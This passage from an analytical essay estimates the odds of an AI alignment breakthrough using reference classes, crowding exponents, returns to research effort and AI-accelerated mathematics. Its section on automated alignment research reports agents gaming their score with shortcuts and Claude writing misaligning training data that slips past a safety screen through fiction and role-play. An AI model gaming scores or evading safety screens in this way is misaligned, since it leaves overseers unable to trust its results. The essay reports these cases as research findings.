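Only one of the four ideas made the field's main practical problem solvable with little effort. The laws of thermodynamics were one of the great discoveries in physics, but they wouldn't count as a breakthrough in boiler safety by the definition used here for alignment.

Dearnaley thinks this is the normal pattern in safety. Engineers add one precaution after another, study failures and fix the cases they missed until the remaining risk is acceptable. He expects alignment to resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography, where one discovery can settle a problem. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak also argues that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety. He thinks it will take several layers of defence and a lot of work on safety infrastructure before and after companies release a model.

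Aviation shows how much separate improvements can achieve together. The chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar, cockpit warnings, crew training and accident investigations all contributed, and no single discovery explains the fall.

Hubinger thinks the problem is harder than Dearnaley does, but his view also implies a lot of separate work. He lists nine things the field needs, including ways to read a model's internal reasoning, ways to supervise work that people can't check, and training that makes a model report its own intentions honestly. A breakthrough in one would help with some of the others but probably wouldn't make them unnecessary.

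Layered safeguards work only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer has five safeguards and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If the failures are independent, only 1 act in 100,000 gets past all five. But if there is also a 2% chance that the AI has become capable enough to defeat every safeguard at once, the overall risk is about 2%, and a sixth safeguard of the same sort hardly changes it. Christiano's worry that existing methods could all fail together is about this 2% risk. Aviation engineers rarely face a similar risk, because the weather doesn't adapt to exploit gaps in their precautions.

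Precautions may also depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. Dearnaley points out that engineers couldn't have made flying safe without understanding aerodynamics. He accepts that alignment may need a comparable science, and thinks it is most likely to be missing for the control of systems much more intelligent than people. A field can need both accumulated work and discovery, as rocketry did. Dearnaley estimates that rocketry's early pioneers and theorists put in 250–350 person-years from 1903 to 1945, about 0.01% of the total through Apollo. If alignment is like that, a breakthrough could take fairly little effort and still leave nearly all the work to be done.

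### The fields that people forget

Researchers in all four sciences spent less effort before finding their unifying idea than alignment researchers have spent already. This is some evidence that either alignment is unusually hard or a breakthrough is overdue, but the comparison is biased because we remember these four fields for having succeeded. Few people write histories of sciences that never found a unifying idea, and many of those sciences probably broke up or merged into other fields before anyone counted them.

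The following rough estimate assumes that the four fields are a fair sample of young sciences and uses 775 researcher-years for thermodynamics, the geometric midpoint of its range. A lognormal distribution fitted to the four fields' totals has a median of about 630 researcher-years, with two-thirds of fields within a factor of 11 of the median. Under this distribution, a field has a 13% chance of still lacking its idea after 10,000 researcher-years. If it does, it has a 51% chance of finding the idea by 25,900 researcher-years, the total alignment will reach by the end of 2031 in the reference case.

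That 51% assumes that every young science eventually finds a unifying idea. If one in four never does, the chance falls to 14%. If half never do, it falls to 6%, and if three in four never do, to 2%. The chance falls because permanent failure becomes a likely explanation for such a long wait.

The guessed sizes matter less than the share of failures. Leaving out public-key cryptography, the most unusual case, raises the 51% to 93%, because the other three fields are so similar in size that the curve gives little probability to a longer wait. But if half of all young sciences fail, the 6% falls only to 4%. All these figures are too high for a breakthrough that greatly reduces the work of alignment, since most unifying ideas don't make the practical problem much easier. If only one in four did, as in this small sample, the 6% would become about 1.4%.

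### Whether any reference class is valid

Some critics would reject this use of reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no valid reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

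Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic impact should happen even though nobody has seen one. Alignment researchers have made many small advances too, but nobody knows how the frequency of advances falls with their importance, so researchers can't estimate the chance of a breakthrough in the same way.

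Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to using such numbers in public policy. They argue that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a forecaster's intuition isn't one. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they think it may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation deciding how much to spend on research therefore faces a lower standard than a government that wants to ban a product.

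Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for a breakthrough than for extinction. People have never gone extinct, but they have often solved hard research problems and often failed to. Narayanan and Kapoor say that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. An alignment breakthrough likewise belongs among solved conjectures, ambitious technologies and the unifying ideas of young sciences. They answer that AI extinction is far more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind, but that is harder to argue about a research result.

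Several weak reference classes can still limit a guess even when none is good enough to supply one. A forecaster who gives alignment a 60% chance of a breakthrough within five years has to explain why it should do so much better than famous conjectures and ambitious technologies, which mostly suggest 12% or less. Refusing to use a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a funder choosing a budget acts on some view of the odds, whether or not she writes it down.

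The reference classes aren't independent. Most of them were easy to find only because somebody succeeded, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks. They also limit high estimates much better than low ones, because every class contains problems that people solved, and none can rule out that alignment is a problem nobody will ever solve. The comparison can therefore help a funder judge whether the five-year chance is closer to 5% or 50%, but it can't help much in distinguishing 1% from 5%.

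## How the chance of a breakthrough changes with the number of researchers

Reference classes put rough limits on the chance of a breakthrough, but a funder also needs to know how much the chance would rise if more people worked on alignment. The estimates so far treat every researcher-year alike, which implies that 2,000 people working for one year achieve as much as 200 working for ten. The 2,000 would probably achieve less, because they are more likely to repeat each other's work and can't build on any result that takes longer than a year to get.

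### The crowding exponent

Economists allow for this by adding an exponent to the model of research that Davidson took from Charles Jones. If A is the level of knowledge, L the number of researchers and δ a constant, then

speed of progress = δ × L^c × A^f

The exponent f is Davidson's φ, which measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders the next step. The new exponent, c, is the *crowding exponent*. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if c is 1, raises it by 41% if c is 0.5, and has no effect if c is 0. If c is 0.5 and we ignore f, 200 people working for ten years make about three times as much progress as 2,000 people working for one year.

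If every step forward is equally likely to be the breakthrough, the arrival rate is also proportional to L^c. In the reference case, about 1,900 people work on alignment at the end of 2026, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 5.2% chance of a breakthrough within five years. The table shows how that chance changes if twice as many people work in the field throughout those five years.

| Crowding exponent | Arrival rate | Five-year chance if we simply multiply the rate | Five-year chance under the semi-informative prior |
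|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| 0 | Stays the same | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The last column is lower because Davidson counts trials by percentage increases in total effort. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the total by the end of 2031 from 25,900 to 41,900 researcher-years, but the number of trials would rise only from 22.6 to 34. So even without crowding, doubling the field raises the chance of a breakthrough by less than half.

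The crowding exponent matters when somebody changes the size of the field, but it doesn't affect the 5.2%. Crowding slows alignment research and also slowed the fields in the reference classes, so the two effects cancel if all the fields grow steadily and have the same exponent.

### Harder ideas or too many people?

The best-known evidence that extra researchers achieve less comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which divides the growth rate of an output by the number of researchers trying to increase it. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by the end. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since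 the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by less than half, so growth per researcher has halved about every 13 years.

We can't tell from these figures how much crowding there is. When the number of researchers grows steadily, the same figures could mean that ideas have become harder to find (a low f) or that researchers get in each other's way (a low c). For transistors, a crowding exponent of 1 with an f of 0.8 gives the same growth as an exponent of 0.5 with an f of 0.9. Bloom and colleagues used an exponent of 1 for their main results and wrote that there was no consensus on the right value. When they used 3/4 instead, growth per researcher in the US economy halved every 17 years.

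Which explanation is right matters to funders. If ideas are getting harder to find, an idea takes about the same number of researcher-years whether people do the work quickly or slowly. If crowding is the problem, the same amount of work achieves more when it is spread over a longer time, so steady funding is better than a late rush of hiring. Bloom and colleagues also expect crowding to be worse when a field expands suddenly than when it grows gradually. Alignment research doubles in size about every four years, whereas US research as a whole took about 16 years to double.

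### What happens in large fields

Comparing fields of different sizes comes closer to measuring crowding. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) makes this comparison using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Its index classes a paper as disruptive if most of the later papers that cite it don't also cite the work it was based on, which suggests that the paper replaced the earlier work instead of adding to it.

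The table uses their estimates of the share of new papers that rank among the most disruptive 5% of all papers. The last column is that share multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Highly disruptive papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The first tenfold increase in papers therefore produces about four times as many highly disruptive ones, and the second produces only 1.7 times as many. If the number of papers is a fair proxy for the number of researchers, this implies crowding exponents of about 0.6 and 0.2. Counting every paper that is more disruptive than not gives an exponent of about 0.7. Alignment researchers probably publish between 1,000 and 10,000 papers a year, so the higher exponents are more relevant to them.

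Chu and Evans suggest that this pattern arises because readers who can't keep up judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, and because new ideas face so much competition that none gets enough attention. The list of the 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from year to year in a field that publishes 1,000 papers, but much less in one that publishes 100,000. Researchers in a larger alignment field might therefore be more likely to have a good idea but slower to notice it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, on a slightly narrower range of topics, which could make good ideas even slower to get noticed.

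Chu and Evans acknowledge they can't rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they mature, and a mature field may have fewer disruptive discoveries left to make, however many people work in it. They still found an effect of field size after allowing for time.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Researchers also disagree about whether the index can be trusted. Park, Leahey and Funk used a version of it in a famous 2023 *Nature* paper and concluded that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. In an early version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, on a scale from −1 to 1.

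*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, the disruption index gives it the maximum score once it is cited. Such entries are more common in the early years. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 had references. When they removed the entries, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that growing reference lists also push scores down.

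*Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, reported that almost the entire decline disappears once the critics correct the errors. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answer that a fifth of the critics' sample isn't research and includes obituaries and Dr. Seuss books. When they removed the papers without references, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

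*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline in disruptiveness, including several that don't use citations. The review is not fully independent of the work by Park, Leahey and Funk, because they are three of its five authors and its search began with papers that cite their work or similar work. One study on the list found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same for six decades while the total number of papers grew enormously. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

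Some decline probably remains after the corrections, but its size is uncertain, and harder ideas could again explain it as easily as crowding. The missing references may also have distorted Chu and Evans's table, since the years with the fewest papers had the worst records. Their finding about the most-cited papers doesn't depend on the index. Young fields are sometimes exceptions to the decline. One study on Wu and colleagues' list found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another found the opposite for AI patents.

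### Duplicated work

Crowding could also lead several people to make the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Public-key cryptography is a later example.

These cases are weaker evidence of crowding in alignment than they seem. Suppose each of 100 researchers has an independent 1% chance of making a certain discovery this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With 200 researchers it is 87%, so doubling the field raises the chance by only about a third, because many of the extra successes duplicate someone else's. But if each researcher's chance is 0.01%, doubling the field raises the chance from 1% to 2%. Duplicate successes are common when a discovery is close, but the estimates for alignment are nearer to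 1% a year than to 63%.

Duplicate failures probably matter more for a hard problem. Few researchers publish approaches that didn't work, so several groups can spend years on the same mistake without knowing about each other. Nobody can count these cases, and lists of simultaneous discoveries leave them out.

### Choosing a number

Recent theoretical work also suggests a crowding exponent well below 1. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models communities in which each researcher repeatedly either takes one step beyond what she knows or catches up with somebody who knows more. If everybody can see who is ahead, those at the front innovate and the rest catch up. Progress is then proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, a crowding exponent of 0.5. With 100 researchers, about 8% of all actions push the front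 forward, and with 10,000, less than 1% do.

If researchers can't tell who is ahead, they copy people at random, and the speed of progress has an upper limit however many join. By Nunn and colleagues' formula, even an infinitely large community moves less than 1.5 times as fast as one person who never stops to learn from others. But their model has only one line of research. Crowding should slow a field with several separate lines less, because a person working on one line doesn't need to keep up with all the others.

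Models of AI progress often use an exponent of about 0.4, with little evidence behind it. Taken literally, it implies that 1,000 average researchers achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which seems too pessimistic. The exponent may also fall as a field grows. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no fixed exponent can be right for very large numbers of researchers. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try some improvements before they can design the next ones. He thinks that a lack of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of working in parallel, and that hardly anybody has studied how much research people can do in parallel.

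A crowding exponent of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for alignment at its present size, though values from 0.2 to 0.8 are hard to rule out. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers for the next five years raises the chance of a breakthrough from 5.2% to 6.7%.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the exponent for alignment is much lower. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), he says that people who can lead new research nearly always pursue their own direction, so they don't speed up existing researchers. He had tried several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction, and none worked. He thinks good partners and support staff might double a leader's speed.

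His toy model assumes that every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years. If the first leader started in 2001, the solution arrives in 2031, even if a thousand others have joined her by then. The crowding exponent is zero, even though nobody duplicates anybody else's work and every approach would succeed.

This result depends on all the paths being equally long. Soares accepts that real paths differ, so extra people help somewhat. Suppose a path can take anything from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely. The average is still 30 years, but the breakthrough comes as soon as someone finishes the shortest path being worked on. The table assumes that everybody starts at the same time.

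| People on separate paths | Average wait if every path takes 30 years | Average wait if paths take 10–50 years | Chance of success within 15 years if paths take 10–50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 13% |
| 2 | 30 years | 23 years | 23% |
| 4 | 30 years | 18 years | 41% |
| 9 | 30 years | 14 years | 70% |
| 19 | 30 years | 12 years | 92% |

Adding a second researcher nearly doubles the chance of success within 15 years, but going from 9 researchers to 19 raises it by only a third. Success within ten years is impossible however many people work on the problem. So the value of an extra researcher depends on the deadline, and is greatest when success by then is unlikely but possible.

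Paths may also differ in whether they succeed. If every path takes 30 years and one in ten works, one person has a 10% chance of eventual success. Ten people have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds if their paths fail independently, but success still takes 30 years.

Soares's argument is most worrying for people who haven't started yet. If the shortest path takes ten years, someone who starts a new one in 2027 can't finish before 2037. They could help sooner only by joining a path someone else has begun, a kind of cooperation he thinks rarely works. At a growth rate of 21% a year, at least three-fifths of today's alignment researchers joined in the past five years, so any paths they began after joining are at most five years along.

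His claim is about people who can lead a new line of research, while most of the people in McAleese's count work in teams on shared methods. Their work adds up, at least for steady improvement. But if a breakthrough depends on the leaders, the number of different research paths matters more than the size of the field. Price's law, a rule of thumb that Nunn and colleagues mention, holds that half of a community's research comes from the square root of the number of its members. In a field of 1,900 people, 44 would produce half the research, and doubling the field would add only 18 people to that group.

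### Logarithmic returns

Alignment may consist of many problems instead of one, which can change the returns to extra effort. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, every doubling of effort is equally likely to solve it. In a later post, he argues that something similar holds for total progress in a field with many unrelated problems. People solve the easy and valuable problems first, and if difficulty varies widely, each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns.

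The law implies that a field whose resources grow exponentially should make progress at a constant rate. This matches the number of new drugs approved in the US each year, which has stayed roughly constant while spending has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. For alignment, the law means that the next five years should bring only a fifth as much progress as the previous 25, even though they will include more research.

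According to Cotton-Barratt, the law breaks down at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. A funder who doubled the number of alignment researchers for five years would get 1.5 times as much progress over that period under the logarithmic rule and 1.7 times as much under the square-root rule.

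However, a field could progress by solving a hundred small problems without making a breakthrough on the problem that matters. We can use the law to estimate the chance of a breakthrough only if each unit of progress is about equally likely to contain one.

### How much problems differ

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa (2022) uses logarithmic returns to put a limit on how hard a problem can plausibly be. He defines tractability as the share of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10% as typical. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, but such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than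 this, so most have a tractability between 1% and 100% per doubling.

The estimates for alignment are near the bottom of that range. In the reference case, the next doubling of total effort has a 7% chance of producing a breakthrough if the first-trial probability is 1/100, 3.8% if it is 1/300 and 1.5% if it is 1/1,000. Only a very low first-trial probability, such as 1/3,000, gives an estimate below the range (0.5%).

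Kwa allows several exceptions, two of which could apply to alignment: the problem may have no solution, or nobody may have a plan for solving it. He gives teleportation as an example of the second, because researchers wouldn't know where to begin. One reader replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said much the same about the core of alignment. ARC does have a plan, so whether the second exception applies to alignment is a matter of opinion.

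The comments on Kwa's post also discuss how low an estimate can reasonably go. Suppose a school student has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One comment argues that she should still give herself more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, because she might find a trick, unless she has strong evidence that the problem is very hard. Somebody objected that less than 1% would be reasonable if she had tried everything she knew. The reply accepted this for some kinds of problem but not for others, depending partly on whether she can learn new methods. Alignment researchers can learn new methods, and they also get new AI systems to study every few months, so their chances should fall more slowly than the student's.

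### Is an early researcher worth more?

Under logarithmic returns, an additional researcher-year is worth 100 times as much after 100 researcher-years of work in a field as it is after 10,000. Under the square-root rule for new fields, it is worth ten times as much. Either way, the first researchers should be the most valuable, because they can choose the easiest problems.

Some fields have started more slowly than that. Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per clinical trial in cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling steeply. A new field may lack the tools, data and trained people that make research productive, as well as organisations that can use the money. One reader of Kwa's post looked into funding work on adapting to extreme heat and couldn't find anybody to fund. She also pointed out that a field may be small because people have good reasons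 to think it is hopeless. In a new field the crowding exponent could even be above 1 for a while, since each newcomer gives the others somebody to learn from.

Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, describe how a small field might explore in many directions until it settles on a fruitful set of shared ideas, which then attract more people. In that case, the breakthrough would cause the growth. Alignment, however, has grown without agreeing on such ideas.

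An early researcher can also be valuable because later researchers use her work. Suppose that in 2001 somebody had built a tool that made every alignment researcher 1% more productive. In the reference case, it would have added only 1.4 researcher-years in its first five years, but 99 by the end of 2026 if people had kept using it. The same tool built today would add 159 by the end of 2031. Much of what people built for alignment before modern language models is of little use now. This favours the later tool, unless AI changes so much in the next five years that researchers have to start again.

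## What happens to the estimate when AI does the research

The estimates so far count only human work. By October 2026, however, OpenAI's agents were working several times as many hours as its researchers, so a forecaster who measures effort has to decide how much to count an agent's hour. If she ignores the agents' work, her estimate for alignment stays at 5% even if AI ends up doing most of the research, but counting an agent's hour the same as a person's may be just as inaccurate. Mathematics is the best place to look for evidence, because AI has already sped it up and we can compare the field's record before and after that happened.

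### Erdős problems

From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems moved from open to solved, or between five and six a month, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In October 2025 mathematicians started asking chatbots whether anyone had already solved the rest. By February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 more, or roughly 25 a month, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* For most of these, the chatbots found old solutions in the literature. For many others, a model combined known theorems into a new or better solution, usually in conversation with a mathematician. For at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human help.

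Google DeepMind ran a more systematic test in December 2025, when it gave all 700 problems then listed as open to an AI agent called Aletheia. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened to the answers:

- 212 passed the agent's own check, and people could clearly mark 200 of those right or wrong.
- 137 of the 200 were wrong.
- 50 were correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask.
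- 8 solved the intended problem, but somebody had solved it before.
- 5 solved all or part of the intended problem and seemed to be new.

The agent made new progress on 0.7% of the problems, producing five new results. Feng and colleagues thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. They spent longer searching for earlier solutions than checking the mathematics, and the search cut the number of new results from nine to five.

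The models improved quickly after that. In May 2026 another DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. That month an OpenAI model also disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. By August, Bloom's list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

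### The famous problems

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 6 October the company released results on 372 more problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The paper also reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

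On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that he had worked with internal versions of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean long, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal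 version passed computer proof checkers.

### What this does to a base rate of 1/170

Bergal estimated from conjectures on Wikipedia that an open problem has a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 open problems in a year. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 within weeks, or ten years' worth. A forecaster using 1/170 would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026.

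The comparison probably overstates AI's ability somewhat. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, many of which may be easier than conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* notes that the company hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this by fixing its list in advance. Bloom chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and five models each had $300 to spend per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. The unreleased models behind the autumn's proofs are stronger and would probably do better.

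The same GPT-6 Astra did very well on research problems that people had already solved. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven for $36 in total, and a system built on Astra solved nine. A model can therefore be good at finding short solutions that exist and still fail on most hard open problems, and nobody knows whether alignment has a short solution.

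The estimate of 1/170 per calendar year is now out of date for mathematics. It depended on both the difficulty of the conjectures and how much work mathematicians did each year, and AI has greatly increased the amount of work. A prior based on total effort can account for this increase. Suppose a conjecture had a first-trial probability of 1/170 and has been through 100 failed trials, where each trial is a 4.3% increase in total effort. Doubling total effort would give it a 6% chance of being solved, which is about the share of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI fully solved. The release also included 90 (18%) of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as most important. A forecaster would have to assume a twelvefold increase in total effort to expect that success rate.

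The October results look roughly like what we would expect if AI had multiplied all previous work on these problems by between two and twelve. That favours keeping the prior and counting AI labour as additional effort, instead of replacing 1/170 with a new yearly rate. A new rate wouldn't hold for long, since the remaining problems are the ones AI couldn't solve.

### How much is an agent worth?

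Research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, measures how often the company's agents finish tasks from its research without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

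OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The agents also contributed much less to ideas than to carrying them out. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every key idea they named in two recent models. Pre-training researchers, however, developed some ideas for the newer model in conversation with an agent, and one of them said the agent had found key insights.

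We can convert this work into researcher-years in at least two ways, which give very different answers. One is to count hours. In October each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day. Over a year, that is about nine times as many workdays as a person puts in. With the researcher's own work included, this suggests that agents multiply research labour by about ten.

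OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents multiply labour by only about 1.7. This figure seems a better guide to current agents, because it reflects how useful the researchers find them. It may be a little low, though, because in another survey 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

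Hours are also a poor measure because the work per solution varies widely. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026). That could be as much as 440 researcher-years. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

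### AI systems doing alignment research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) tested AI on a real alignment problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A method's score was the percentage it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. The Claude copies ran their own experiments, shared their findings, and closed 97% after another five days. They used about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000.

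The method worked less well on new tasks, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming, and it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The agents also looked for shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore its teacher.

In a second Anthropic experiment, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), researchers asked Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned but still pass a safety screen. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

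Both experiments show that AI can do useful alignment research when it has a score to improve. They also show that an agent may, with enough attempts, find a way to raise its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Nobody has a way to score whether a new idea would keep a superhuman system honest.

### Why ideas about alignment are harder to automate

Hardly anybody could read 17 million lines of Lean, but people can trust the proof because a computer checked it. No computer can check whether a model will stay honest once it detects that nobody can catch it lying. A researcher could define honesty formally and prove that a model satisfies the definition, but the definition might be wrong. In the DeepMind test on Erdős problems, which are much easier to state than alignment, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the wrong question.

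Checkable answers also help models improve, because a model can learn from its mistakes when its answers are marked right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason AI became so good at mathematics so fast. If people can only judge whether an argument about alignment sounds convincing, training will reward convincing arguments, including wrong ones. Bowkis and colleagues worry about ten papers that share one mistaken assumption, which is more likely if the papers come from ten copies of the same model than from ten people.

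People would then have to do the checking, which limits how much AI labour they can use. DeepMind's team graded 200 answers to find five new results, or one in every 40. If alignment proposals had the same success rate and each took a researcher a week to assess, she would find about one good new idea a year, however many proposals the AI systems wrote.

Some work also has to happen in order, because researchers may need the result of one training run before they can design the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

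These limits apply much less to some kinds of breakthrough than to others. ARC's work is largely mathematical, and its predictions are easy to test. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could plausibly speed that work up a lot. Such an AI would probably help less with deciding whether a safety case has left out an important risk.

### The reference case with more labour

Suppose that from 2027 to 2031 AI multiplies the labour of every alignment researcher by ten. The field then adds about 159,000 researcher-years to its first 10,000, instead of 15,900, and the total becomes 16.9 times as large. This growth equals 67 successive rises of 4.3%, each counted as one trial, compared with 22.6 without AI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 113 failed trials so far, the chance of a breakthrough is 67/(299 + 113 + 67), or 14%. Under the log-uniform prior with a limit of 3.5 million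 researcher-years, the chance is ln 16.9 / ln 350, or 48%.

| Rule | People only | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative, 1/100 | 10% | 24% | 36% |
| Semi-informative, 1/300 | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| Semi-informative, 1/1,000 | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Log-uniform, up to 3.5 million researcher-years | 16% | 48% | 87% |
| Log-uniform, up to 35 million researcher-years | 12% | 35% | 62% |

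With 1/300, a hundred times as much labour raises the chance only about fourfold, because each further 4.3% rise takes more work than the last. The 87% depends mostly on an arbitrary limit, the 3.5 million researcher-years at which its prior makes success certain. A hundredfold increase would bring total effort to 1.6 million researcher-years, nearly half of that limit. The choice of prior matters more with this much AI labour, because the two estimates differ by 64 percentage points, compared with about 11 for human work alone.

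The semi-informative estimates also fall under less generous assumptions. For 1/300:

- a 20% initial chance that no breakthrough is possible lowers the 14% and 23% to 10% and 17%;
- a crowding exponent of 0.5 means that tenfold labour speeds up progress only 3.2 times and hundredfold labour only ten times, which lowers them to 11% and 18% if crowding slowed the fields in the reference classes equally;
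- if AI can't speed up a fifth of the work, even a hundredfold gain on the rest speeds up the whole by a factor of only 4.8, and the 23% falls to 11%;
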